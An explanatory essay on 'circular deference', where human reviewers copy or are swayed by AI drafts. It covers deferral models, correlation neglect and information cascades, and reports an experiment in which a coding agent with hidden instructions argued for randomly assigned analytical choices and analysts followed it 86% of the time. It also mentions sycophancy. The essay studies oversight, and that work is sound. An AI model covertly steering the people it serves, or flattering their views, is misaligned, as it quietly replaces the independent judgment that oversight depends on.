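# Rubber-Stamping and Circular Deference Between AI Systems and Human Reviewers

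## What circular deference is and why AI systems hand decisions to people

Circular deference is a failure in which an AI system leaves a decision to a person, the person takes their answer from the system, and neither judges the question independently. The result looks like an ordinary human decision, with a name and a date on it. This failure can happen wherever an organization has AI prepare work for someone to approve, and it does the most damage on questions that people reserve for human judgment because no calculation settles them.

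### A funding decision

Suppose the director of a small foundation asks an AI assistant whether to fund two years of salary for a chemist who wants to research an unusual idea and has published little. The assistant reads the proposal and the foundation's past grants. It replies that the director should decide, because the choice depends on how much risk the foundation wants to take, and it attaches a letter recommending approval. The director changes two words and signs the letter.

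It is *deferral* when the assistant passes the decision to the director. The director is the *reviewer*, the person who decides, approves or signs. The letter is a *draft*, which is any answer, recommendation or proposed action that the AI shows the reviewer. Whether to back the chemist is a *judgment call*, a decision settled by priors, experience or values because the evidence leaves more than one defensible answer. An AI system's *lean* is the option it favors on such a call, which here is approval. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, and that these decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

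It is unclear who made this decision. The assistant took a side by writing a letter that recommended approval, but it presented the matter as open. Its lean may have come from patterns in its training data, the order in which the chemist listed the project's strengths, or the way the director phrased the question. Nobody at the foundation chose that lean as policy. The director certainly judged two words. She may have judged much more, but the file doesn't show whether she did. A board member who opens the file a year later will find a note leaving the matter to a human, followed by a human's signature. Both are accurate, but together they suggest that a human decided the matter, which may never have happened.

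The signature did matter in one sense, since no money would have moved without it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this kind of human role a gate, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision until the person acts. They contrast it with a switch, where the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it. The director would have been a switch if the foundation's rules had released the grant unless she objected within two days. But Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal role, gate or switch, may differ completely in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it.

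The same gap exists in the law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory human check can satisfy its wording. They read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as more demanding, because it requires that people oversee high-risk systems effectively. A person who must approve every decision, but clicks "approve" without real judgment, takes part in the process without overseeing the system.

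### Would the outcome have differed had the AI leaned the other way?

That question is the test for circular deference. We can apply it by imagining that the director had the same proposal and the same amount of time that afternoon, but received an equally competent and honest letter recommending rejection. The original draft's lean decided the outcome if she would have signed that letter too, but not if she would still have approved the grant.

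The swap makes sense only because this is a judgment call, so both letters can be sound. If the question had a right answer, a letter arguing for the wrong one would have to contain a mistake, and a careful reader might catch it.

Nobody can run the test on a single decision, since the director gets one draft and not the other. Over many decisions one can estimate it as a difference between two probabilities:

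P(approve | the AI leans toward approval) − P(approve | the AI leans toward rejection)

A difference of 0 means that, on average, the lean had no effect, and a difference of 1 means that it decided every case. To measure this properly, someone has to set the lean at random, as Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did with a coin flip for professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). The average can also hide the AI's influence, because a few reviewers who reliably do the opposite of what it suggests would cancel out a few who follow it.

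Baum and Laux's counterfactual test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. A director who read proposals for twenty years before she had an assistant passes easily, but she can still sign whichever letter arrives today without judging the proposal herself. Reversing which way the assistant's recommendation leans shows whether she used her ability to judge alone, while Baum and Laux's test only establishes that she has it.

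Now consider three versions of the afternoon.

One case shows circular deference in its simplest form. The director corrects two words in the first line and signs without reading the rest. If the document had leaned the other way, the chemist would have received a rejection.

In another case, she had read the proposal on the train and decided to fund it before she opened the assistant's reply. The draft only saved her some typing. If it had recommended the opposite, she would have thrown it away and written her own letter. The file looks the same as it does when she signs without reading, so the file alone can't prove which of the two happened.

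*Independent judgment* is a judgment formed from the case itself, which would not have changed merely because the AI favored another answer. Swapping the AI's lean checks only the second half of that definition. A director who approves everything from the chemist's university would pass without having judged the case. It also matters whether the director told the assistant what she thought. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the view their user seems to hold. If her question revealed that she liked the project, the recommendation may have been her own opinion repeated, and she would be wrong to count it as a second one.

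The third version is the hard one. The director reads the whole letter, thinks about it, and is persuaded by its argument. She could explain the decision to her board. She has done everything a sensible institution would ask of her, and being moved by good arguments is a large part of what we mean by judgment. But if a letter for rejection would have persuaded her just as well, then her reading was real but did not decide the outcome, which depended on whatever determined the option the letter supported.

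A judge who is persuaded by a barrister is still judging, because the court hears a barrister on each side. The director heard only one side, from a source that had told her it was not taking one. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an early technical research agenda, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the example of a busy executive whose advisers make important choices easier to evaluate, but who is open to accidental or intentional manipulation as a result of relying on them. They suggest that AI systems which help people deliberate may need a working definition of "misleading". Such a definition would be useful, but it would not help here, because every sentence in the letter may be true and fair.

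She would presumably have turned down a letter that made a foolish case, but her review gave her no way to choose among the defensible options, and on a judgment call that was the part the assistant had left to her. If the opposite letter would also have persuaded her, this is circular deference, however carefully she read. If she would have read the opposite letter and still approved, because the proposal itself answered her main worry, the judgment was hers and the assistant helped her reach it. She probably cannot tell which happened, since being persuaded feels the same in both cases. Herdagdelen and colleagues also leave open whether the agent persuaded their analysts or the analysts simply went along, but either way the agent's leaning had settled most of the analysis.

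### Why a system should defer at all

Even if the director is going to sign whatever arrives, the foundation has two different reasons not to save her the trouble by letting the assistant decide, and those reasons fail in different ways.

One reason for an AI assistant to hand a decision to a person is that the assistant may not be good at making it. AI systems improve fastest on tasks where examples are plentiful and answers can be checked quickly. Herdagdelen and colleagues observe that as AI grows more capable at tasks with verifiable answers, such as writing code, judgment calls become a larger part of experts' work. Grant-making gives an AI system little to learn from. A small foundation may make thirty grants a year, each takes years to show results, and the foundation seldom finds out what would have happened to the projects it turned down. An assistant that answers the cases it handles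 well and defers the rest is practicing *selective prediction*, and researchers use formal models of deferral to work out when handing over a case is worthwhile.

The director has the same shortage of feedback as the assistant, so thin data is a reason to hand her the decision only if she knows something the assistant doesn't. Perhaps she has met the chemist, or remembers a similar grant that went badly. If she then copies the draft, she leaves that knowledge out of the decision, and the foundation gets the assistant's uncertain guess with her approval.

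The other reason is that some decisions belong to particular people, regardless of who is more skilled. Critch and Krueger list "deference to humans" among their research directions and define it as an AI system actively deferring to humans on certain decisions, possibly even when the system judges that it better understands what is right or what the humans will later prefer. Their analogy is a doctor who is confident that an alert patient should have an anesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask for his consent, even though she expects him to refuse, and she may not slip the drug in with his other medication.

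Allan's consent is worth having because he might say no. If Betty instead hands a drowsy Allan a form with "yes" already ticked and he signs it, she has asked and he has answered, but asking him no longer serves its purpose. This would be a failure even if the anesthetic did him good. The same is true of the funding case, where the grant might turn out very well without the director ever having decided to make it.

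Critch and Krueger also wanted deference for the sake of corrigibility, which means that an AI system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They argue that such a system should seek correction as a matter of policy, above all before decisions that could make later correction harder. They also warn that too much deference can be harmful. If a system that runs a city's electrical grid defers to a single person on whether to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. They cite earlier work by Milli and colleagues showing that requiring direct obedience lowers performance, so they call for experiments to find the balance between deference and autonomy.

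All of this concerns whether the system should hand over a decision. Older work on handovers also mostly ignored what the system should send along with it. Critch and Krueger describe Electric Elves, a system that scheduled meetings and ordered meals for researchers at the University of Southern California over six months. It decided when to transfer control by weighing the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of getting a reply in time, and the harm from delay and from rearranging plans. That seems adequate for scheduling meetings, but none of these factors covers whether the person would just repeat the system's suggestion.

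### Neighboring terms

Researchers already had names for several problems that arise when people work with machines. These problems overlap with circular deference, and it is easy to mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of another.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first number, answer or framing on later judgments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. Anchoring can lead to circular deference, but it comes in degrees. A director who had $180,000 in mind and settles on $200,000 after seeing a draft for $250,000 has been influenced by the draft but has still made her own decision. A director who signs the draft unread shows no anchoring, because she had not formed a judgment that it could influence.

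*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed decades of experiments and found it in experts as well as novices. They linked complacency, a closely related problem, to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a director. Researchers usually detect automation bias through mistakes, such as a pilot trusting a faulty display over a working one, but the letter about the chemist contains no mistake. Automation bias also concerns only the person, whereas circular deference requires two parties, one of which has left the decision to the other.

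*Rubber-stamping* means approving a draft without examining the case enough to be able to reject it. The unread signature is both rubber-stamping and circular deference. But if a clerk signs a computer's loan refusals without reading them, and everyone knows that policy leaves the decision to the computer, that is rubber-stamping without circular deference, because nobody thought the clerk was deciding. The persuaded director is the reverse case. She examined the draft closely enough to be able to reject it, but its lean may still have settled the outcome. Remedies that only make people read more carefully may therefore not be enough.

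Organizations often check for rubber-stamping by measuring the *override rate*, the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change. By this measure, the director counts as an active reviewer because she changed two words.

Most research judges good practice by *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is simple to score when the correct answers are known. Suppose a radiologist sees an AI system's readings of 100 scans, and biopsies later show that 80 were correct and 20 were wrong. She accepted 76 of the correct readings and 15 of the wrong ones, so she under-relied on the system in 4 cases and over-relied on it in 15. These results show that she mainly needs to get better at catching the system's errors.

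The calculation is impossible without the biopsies. Herdagdelen and colleagues make this point about research on over-reliance in general, which assumes that each decision has a true answer. Mitchell and colleagues note a similar difficulty with the long texts and code that current systems produce, which often have no single correct version to check against.

The foundation has no good substitute for an answer key. Experts would split on the chemist, which is what makes the question a judgment call, so scoring the director against a panel's majority would measure conformity. Judging her by whether the project succeeds would confuse a good bet with a lucky one, and it would give no result for rejected applicants. Asking her later whether she stands by the decision would not help either, because the draft may have supplied the reasons she now gives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller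 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of oversight that meets a similar obstacle. It requires oversight to be deliberate and effective, where effective means reducing how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A signature that nobody thinks about is not deliberate. Effectiveness is harder to judge, because when funding and refusing were both reasonable, it is hard to say which harm a better review would have prevented.

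Swapping which way the draft leans needs no answer key, which is a great advantage on judgment calls. However, it measures only how much the AI influences the decision, not how much it should. A director whom no draft could move would score zero, but she would be wasting the assistant. How far a draft should move her depends on whether it contains anything about the chemist that she didn't already know.

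## What a second opinion is worth when it is not independent

When an organization passes a hard case to a person, it hopes to get the conclusion that person would have reached from the case alone. Researchers who calculate when an AI system should defer usually assume the same independence. That is reasonable if the person sees only the case. If she also sees a draft, her answer may add far less than they expect, and the difference can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

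### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Selective prediction has a short formal description. Write x for a case, m(x) for the machine's answer and h(x) for the human's. The system as a whole then outputs

- h(x) if it defers on x,
- m(x) otherwise.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula for a system that looks for animals in photos from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. A group of AI models gives each photo a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it surely contains an animal, and the system defers to a person when the score falls inside a middle band. Bondi and colleagues chose the edges of the band by trying many pairs of values on past data, looking for the pair that made the combined system most accurate without sending people too many photos.

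The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how a classifier can trade accuracy against the number of cases it refuses to answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain that this approach gives every refusal the same penalty c. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident, so a refusal penalty of 0.1 means answering only when it is at least 90% sure. Because the penalty is fixed, this threshold is the same whether a refused case goes to a specialist or a trainee.

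*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which replaces Chow's fixed penalty for handing a case to a person with the loss from that person's own answer on the case. In the paper's example, a model that detects skin cancer is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's approach, it should hand these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, it may be better for the model to answer despite its low confidence.

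Mozannar and Sontag then found a way to train such a system so that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, it approaches the best possible rule. They add "defer" to the labels that the classifier can choose, and in training they reward that choice on examples where the expert was right. The best rule is to defer on x when

P(the human is right | x) ≥ P(the machine's best answer is right | x)

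Researchers normally estimate the left-hand side from answers that people gave on their own, and then use it to predict what people will do as part of the system. This assumes that people behave the same way in a team with an AI as they do alone. Madras and colleagues describe the human's function h as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Bondi and colleagues point out that most earlier work made this assumption, and their own experiment found that accuracy on deferred photos changed with what people were shown about the AI.

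The assumption is still common. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) say that most of these methods would work just as well if the "expert" were software. They relax one part of the assumption by letting the expert's accuracy change over time, and cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the paper's model, though, the expert's accuracy depends on when the case arrives, not on a draft.

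Once the system shows the reviewer its draft, her answer h(x) becomes h(x, m(x)), which depends on both the case and the machine's answer. If she ignores the draft, the old formula still holds. If she always returns the draft unchanged, then h(x, m(x)) = m(x), and the system outputs the machine's answer whether or not it defers to her.

A few researchers do build advice into the human's function. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) have the system choose both who gets a case and what advice to send with it, which can be none. Their advice is additional evidence, such as retrieved passages, rather than the system's own verdict. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) is closer to the problem of drafts. It models how likely a person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts her initial judgment, and it lets the system withhold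 the recommendation.

### What copying does to accuracy

Suppose an insurer's AI system settles routine claims and defers 100 difficult ones to a reviewer, who must decide whether each is fraudulent. The system attaches a draft answer to each deferred claim. Investigators later establish which claims were fraudulent, and 60 of the drafts turn out to be right. Without the drafts, the reviewer would get 75% of the claims right, both among those where the draft is right and among those where it is wrong.

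Now suppose that she copies 80% of the drafts, without regard to which claims they concern, and judges the rest herself. Her accuracy is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.63

The insurer deferred these claims to a reviewer who is right 75% of the time on her own, but the final decisions are only 3 percentage points more accurate than the drafts. The loss is worse on the 40 wrong drafts, where the insurer most needs her. She would have corrected 75% of them alone, but now she corrects one only if she judges the claim herself and gets it right, which happens 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of the time.

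| How the reviewer works | Wrong drafts corrected (of 40) | Right drafts spoiled (of 60) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Chance that a draft she approves is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every claim herself | 30 | 15 | 75 | 82% |
| Copies 80% of drafts | 6 | 3 | 63 | 63% |
| Copies every draft | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60% |

The last column shows how confident someone else can be in a draft she has approved. An unchecked draft is right 60% of the time. Approval from a reviewer who judged the claim herself raises that to 82%, but approval from the reviewer who copies most drafts raises it only to 63%.

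She also approves 91 of the 100 drafts, so a manager who assumed that every draft she approved was correct would think the system was right 91% of the time. This matters for systems that learn when to defer as they go. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass work to busy experts. Its system estimates the model's accuracy from completed reviews. If the experts copied the model's answers, those estimates would be too high, and the system would keep cases it should hand over.

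The example is generous to the reviewer because people and machines often find the same cases hard. Bondi and colleagues found that people did worse on the photos that the model got wrong. A reviewer like that would give the right answer in fewer than 75% of the cases where the draft is wrong, even if she never saw the draft.

A reviewer who copies 80% of drafts that are right only 60% of the time may have learned to trust the system on other cases. In Bondi and colleagues' data, the AI was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and on 57.7% of those it deferred, which were about 1% of the total. A gap like this is expected because the system defers when its scores are ambiguous. A reviewer may be told, correctly, that the system is about 97% accurate, but that figure comes almost entirely from photos she will never see.

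The difference is large enough to reverse what she should do. Suppose her own judgment is right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. If an adviser is right 97% of the time, or odds of about 32 to 1, she should accept the adviser's answer when they disagree. On the deferred photos, the AI's odds are only about 1.4 to 1, so she should keep her own answer. The foundation director is in a similar position if her assistant has added up hundreds of budgets correctly before it drafts a letter about the chemist, because its accuracy with budgets is little evidence of how well it judges chemists.

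### Counting one opinion twice

Copying also misleads whoever reads the file afterwards. Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and that the AI and the reviewer are each right 70% of the time. If both say yes and they judged independently, the chance that the answer is yes is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

If the reviewer copied the AI, the chance that their shared answer is correct is still 70%. A reader who sees two names and assumes two independent judgments will overestimate that chance by 14 points.

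The error can be much larger when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A physician and an AI system each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If the physician's flag only repeats the AI's, the chance stays at 6.5%, and a hospital that treated everyone with two flags would treat about fourteen healthy people for each sick one.

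The reviewer can make the same mistake when she combines the AI's advice with her own judgment. Amin and colleagues study *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In their model, the person and the AI each draw clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always improves the estimate of someone who ignores the overlap. Above one half, a weak AI makes her estimate worse, and only a strong enough one improves it.

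For instance, suppose background knowledge and the physician's own evidence each carry one unit of information. The AI's evidence carries half a unit, and she already has three quarters of it. In their model, her expected squared error is 0.50 without the AI. It falls to 0.49 if she allows for the overlap, but rises to 0.52 if she treats the AI's opinion as new. In that case, consulting the AI makes her estimate worse on average, even though the AI is accurate and has some evidence she lacks.

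In that model the overlap exists before anyone gives advice, because both may have read the same X-ray. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft before forming her own view adds overlap that the case didn't contain. She may then take her agreement with the AI as confirmation.

### Information cascades

Economists have studied how people choose in turn when each can see what others chose but not why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action does not depend on their own private information. Abhijit Banerjee independently described much the same thing that year and called it herding.

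In a simple model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint about whether it is worthwhile, and each hint has, say, a 70% chance of being right. The first person follows her hint. The second can infer that hint from her choice, so he follows his own if it agrees and tosses a coin if it conflicts. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even if her own hint is negative, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

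The line eventually settles on the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is about 75% when p is 70%. A thousand people in a line therefore do only slightly better than one person alone. If eleven people wrote down their hints separately and took a vote, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

When a reviewer checks an AI draft, the AI's choice comes first, hers comes second, and that of the board member or auditor who reads the file comes third. If she believes that the AI's information is better than hers, its choice alone is enough for her to set her own evidence aside. Her decision is then "uninformative to others", as Bikhchandani and colleagues put it, even though following the AI was rational given what she believed.

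But a cascade differs from double counting. The people in the cascade model know how everyone before them reasoned, so they know that a follower's choice is no extra evidence. They lose the information that followers kept to themselves, but they don't become overconfident. The board member can suffer both harms. He never learns what the director knew about the chemist, and he counts her signature as a second opinion.

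*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a line of people who can see each other's private hints as well as their choices. In that line, the shared information keeps growing, and later people become almost certain of the right answer. A signature at the bottom of a letter is only a choice, but a note that the director had met the chemist and doubted she could run a laboratory would be a hint that others could use.

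### Following advice too often, or in the wrong places

Most reviewers accept some advice and reject the rest, rather than copying all of it as assumed so far. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the conventional standard of appropriate reliance, which scores each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. This standard unfairly penalizes someone who follows an adviser with a 90% record and happens to get one of its wrong answers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition has to allow for how little the person knew when she decided.

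*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that the conventional definition combines. The first is a person's reliance level, or how often she goes with the AI when its answer differs from her own initial answer. The second is how well she picks the cases in which to do so. The paper compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses the answer more likely to be right. The appropriate reliance level is that of the ideal decision-maker.

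The person's shortfall can be split into two losses. *Reliance loss* is what even the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the person did. *Discrimination loss* is the rest, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

In the insurance example, the reviewer's own answer would differ from the draft on 45 of the 100 claims. She would be right on 30 of those and the draft on 15. If the claims contained enough information for her to always tell which answer was right, she could follow the draft on only those 15 and get 90 claims right, missing the 10 on which both were wrong. Her reliance level would be one third, or 15 of the 45 disagreements.

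Another reviewer might also follow the draft in a third of the disagreements, but choose them at random. He would get 70 claims right, fewer than the 75 he would get by never looking at the drafts. He follows the AI as often as he should, and all his losses come from his choice of which drafts to follow, so telling him to trust it less or more would not address the problem.

The reviewer who copies 80% of drafts gets 63 claims right, 27 short of the ideal. If she copied just as often but chose the best cases for copying, she would get 69 right. So copying too often accounts for 21 of the 27 missed claims, and choosing the wrong cases accounts for the other 6.

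Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which Bansal and others had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal score from the same answers they were analyzing, which tends to set it too high, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

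The framework can't measure circular deference directly because it requires both an answer key and the person's own answer from before she consulted the AI. A director who opens the draft before thinking about the chemist has no prior answer, so her reliance level is undefined.

### When the adviser is better

One could object that copying is sensible if the AI is better at the task. In the copying model this is easy to check. If the drafts are right with probability a, the reviewer alone with probability r, and she copies a share c of the drafts, her accuracy is

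c × a + (1 − c) × r

Copying more drafts raises the accuracy of the final decisions if a is greater than r and lowers it if a is less than r. If the insurer's drafts were right 90% of the time, a reviewer who was right only 75% of the time when working alone and couldn't tell good drafts from bad would be right most often by copying all of them.

The objection is correct, but it is a stronger argument against deferring these cases than for copying the drafts. Both a and r have to describe the deferred cases, and under Mozannar and Sontag's rule a system defers only where the human is at least as likely to be right as the machine. If the drafts on those cases are right more often than the reviewer, the system shouldn't have deferred. This can easily happen, for example if the system uses a radiologist's accuracy at eight in the morning to decide whether to defer at noon. The insurer should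 then let the system decide and disclose that it does, instead of paying someone to approve its answers.

Copying can also be rational for a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI, because reviewing takes effort. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time when she reviews properly and 50% of the time when she guesses, and she will make the effort only if it adds more than 20 points of accuracy. Without an AI draft, she does the review because it adds 25 points. With a draft that has a 60% chance of being right, a review would add only 15 points, so she signs the draft. Receiving advice that is better than guessing therefore lowers her accuracy from 75% to 60%.

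Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyze a more flexible reviewer, who chooses how much information to gather. The effort this takes depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. She is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the AI is. They prove that advice never makes her decisions worse on average if the truth can take only two values, but sometimes does if it can take three.

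In their medical example, a treatment is worth 3 to the 10% of patients who are severely ill, 1 to the 30% who are at low risk, and −3 to the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Without AI, the physician orders tests. Her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, and the tests cost her 0.244, which leaves 0.120. Suppose an AI system then flags every severely ill patient and nobody else. She treats the patients it flags. Treatment would harm two thirds of the others, so she stops testing and leaves them untreated. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient.

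The physician is better off, since she keeps the whole 0.300, but the quality of her decisions has fallen by 17.6%. The loss falls on low-risk patients whom her tests would have found. The AI made no error and the physician was not biased, so training her to be less trusting would not help. Chen and colleagues recommend that organizations track whether people still order tests, read records and verify answers after they receive advice.

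None of this settles what to do about judgment calls, because for them a and r don't exist and "the better adviser" has no clear meaning. An assistant may be far better at chemistry than the director, which gives her good reason to believe its claims about chemistry but no reason to adopt its tolerance for risk.

A defender of copying could use a measure other than accuracy, such as how often an answer matches what the director would decide after a week's thought. The assistant might match her considered view 90% of the time, while her own answers on a busy afternoon might match it only 75% of the time. Copying would then serve her values better than her own hurried judgment. For small decisions, this may be enough reason to copy.

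For larger decisions, it has two problems. First, some decisions are the director's to make, just as consent is the patient's, however well anyone can predict them. Second, we can only know that the assistant matches her considered view 90% of the time by comparing its drafts with decisions she reached by herself. If she copies every draft, there will be no such decisions to compare, and the assistant will appear to predict her perfectly.

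## Experiments on judgment calls with no settled answer

Even when a decision has no known correct answer, researchers can detect an AI's influence by switching which side it favors and checking whether people's judgments change. Herdagdelen and colleagues ran this test on professional analysts in 2026. Two other experiments, on hiring and on screening early-stage innovations, used different methods to study similar decisions.

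### Fifty analysts and a farm advisory service

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidized an advisory service for its members, and about 40% of them had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or shut it down. It required the service to raise productivity by roughly 3% to 4% but hadn't defined productivity. The participants received data on the farms and had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

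The 50 participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All had passed a test on causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what a program caused, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article about the trial. They were new to farming, though. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that nearly a third had worked as analysts for two years or less.

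The task left four analytical choices open. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favored.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By production | 90% |
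| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the other farms changed over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for known differences between them, such as size.

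A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the options can lead to different advice. Suppose the service persuades farmers to buy more fertilizer, which raises their yield per hectare by 5% and their operating costs per hectare by 3%. Productivity has risen by 5% when measured by land, which meets the board's threshold, but only by 1.05 / 1.03 − 1, or about 1.9%, when measured by cost, which doesn't. Statistics can't determine which measure is right, because that depends on whether the cooperative is shorter of land or money.

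For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip unknown to the analyst decided which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the work reached that point, and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. A fifth coin flip, also unknown to the analyst, decided whether the agent favored rolling out the service or discontinuing it.

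### How often the analysts followed the coin

On the four analytical choices, the analysts agreed with the agent's lean 86% of the time. Because the lean was set by a coin flip, they would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no effect.

The difference between the two probabilities in the swap test was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points.

The two figures describe the same behavior. Suppose 72% of the choices depended on the coin and the other 28% were the analysts' own, meaning they would have made them the same way whatever the agent favored. The coin would match half of that 28% by chance, so 72% + 14% = 86% of choices would agree with the agent.

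Many of the analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change. In 38 cases, however, they had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference that Herdagdelen and colleagues put at 53 points. Each percentage is based on only about 20 cases, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

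These cases also suggest that having a view in advance offers some protection against the lean, which moved the final choice by 53 points among analysts who had already taken a side, compared with 72 points overall. This is weak evidence, because analysts were not randomly assigned to form an early view, and those who did may already have been more stubborn or better informed.

One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before opening the agent. Claude Code wrote the code for the plan, then argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The foundation director who signs a letter unread saves the time it would take to review it, but this analyst had already done the work of judging and still deferred to the agent.

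### From four choices to one recommendation

The agent had less direct effect on the recommendation. When it favored a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favored discontinuing. The registered estimate of the effect was 17 points, with p = 0.069. If the agent's lean had no effect, about 7% of such trials would still produce a result at least this strong, so the trial did not establish an effect by the usual 5% standard.

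The 17 points measure only the effect of the fifth coin flip, which determined what the agent argued for once the estimate existed. The first four flips had already helped to determine whether that estimate was 7% or 1%, and the board's bar then left little to argue about. An analyst whose estimate is 7% will find it hard to justify shutting the service down, whatever the agent says. The result therefore does not show that the analysts kept control of the decision that mattered.

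Weighting shows how this can happen. In a hypothetical cooperative, 80 small farms grow 20% of the crops and 20 large farms grow the rest. The service raises productivity by 6% on the small farms and 1% on the large ones. Weighting every farm equally gives an average gain of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5%, while weighting farms by production gives 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2%. An agent that wins the argument about weighting can therefore influence the decision about the rollout without discussing the rollout itself.

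Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the recommendations from the agent's leans on the four analytical choices alone. They left out analysts who took a middle course, such as a further trial year. The leans correctly predicted 82% of the remaining recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who knew only the four coin flips that set the leans could therefore usually predict what the analyst would recommend to the board.

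The researchers had not committed to this exploratory analysis in advance. With so few recommendations to predict, the true figure could be well below 82%. Still, one would expect this result if the lean moves the choices by 72 points and the choices move the estimate across the bar.

The trial also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this result (p = 0.110) is even less certain than the effect on the recommendation itself.

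This matters for organizations that reserve the final decision for a person. If the Greenfields board told its analyst to use AI for the analysis but write the recommendation unaided, it would protect the step where the agent had the least influence.

### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts filled out a questionnaire on why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their decisions accurately, but 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

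Analysts who had adopted all four of the agent's leans were about as confident in their recommendations as those who had resisted at least once. They averaged 71 and 73, respectively, on the questionnaire's confidence scale, which ran from 0, for a recommendation no better than a coin flip, to 100, for one on which the analyst would stake a professional reputation. None of the 50 guessed that someone had set the agent's position.

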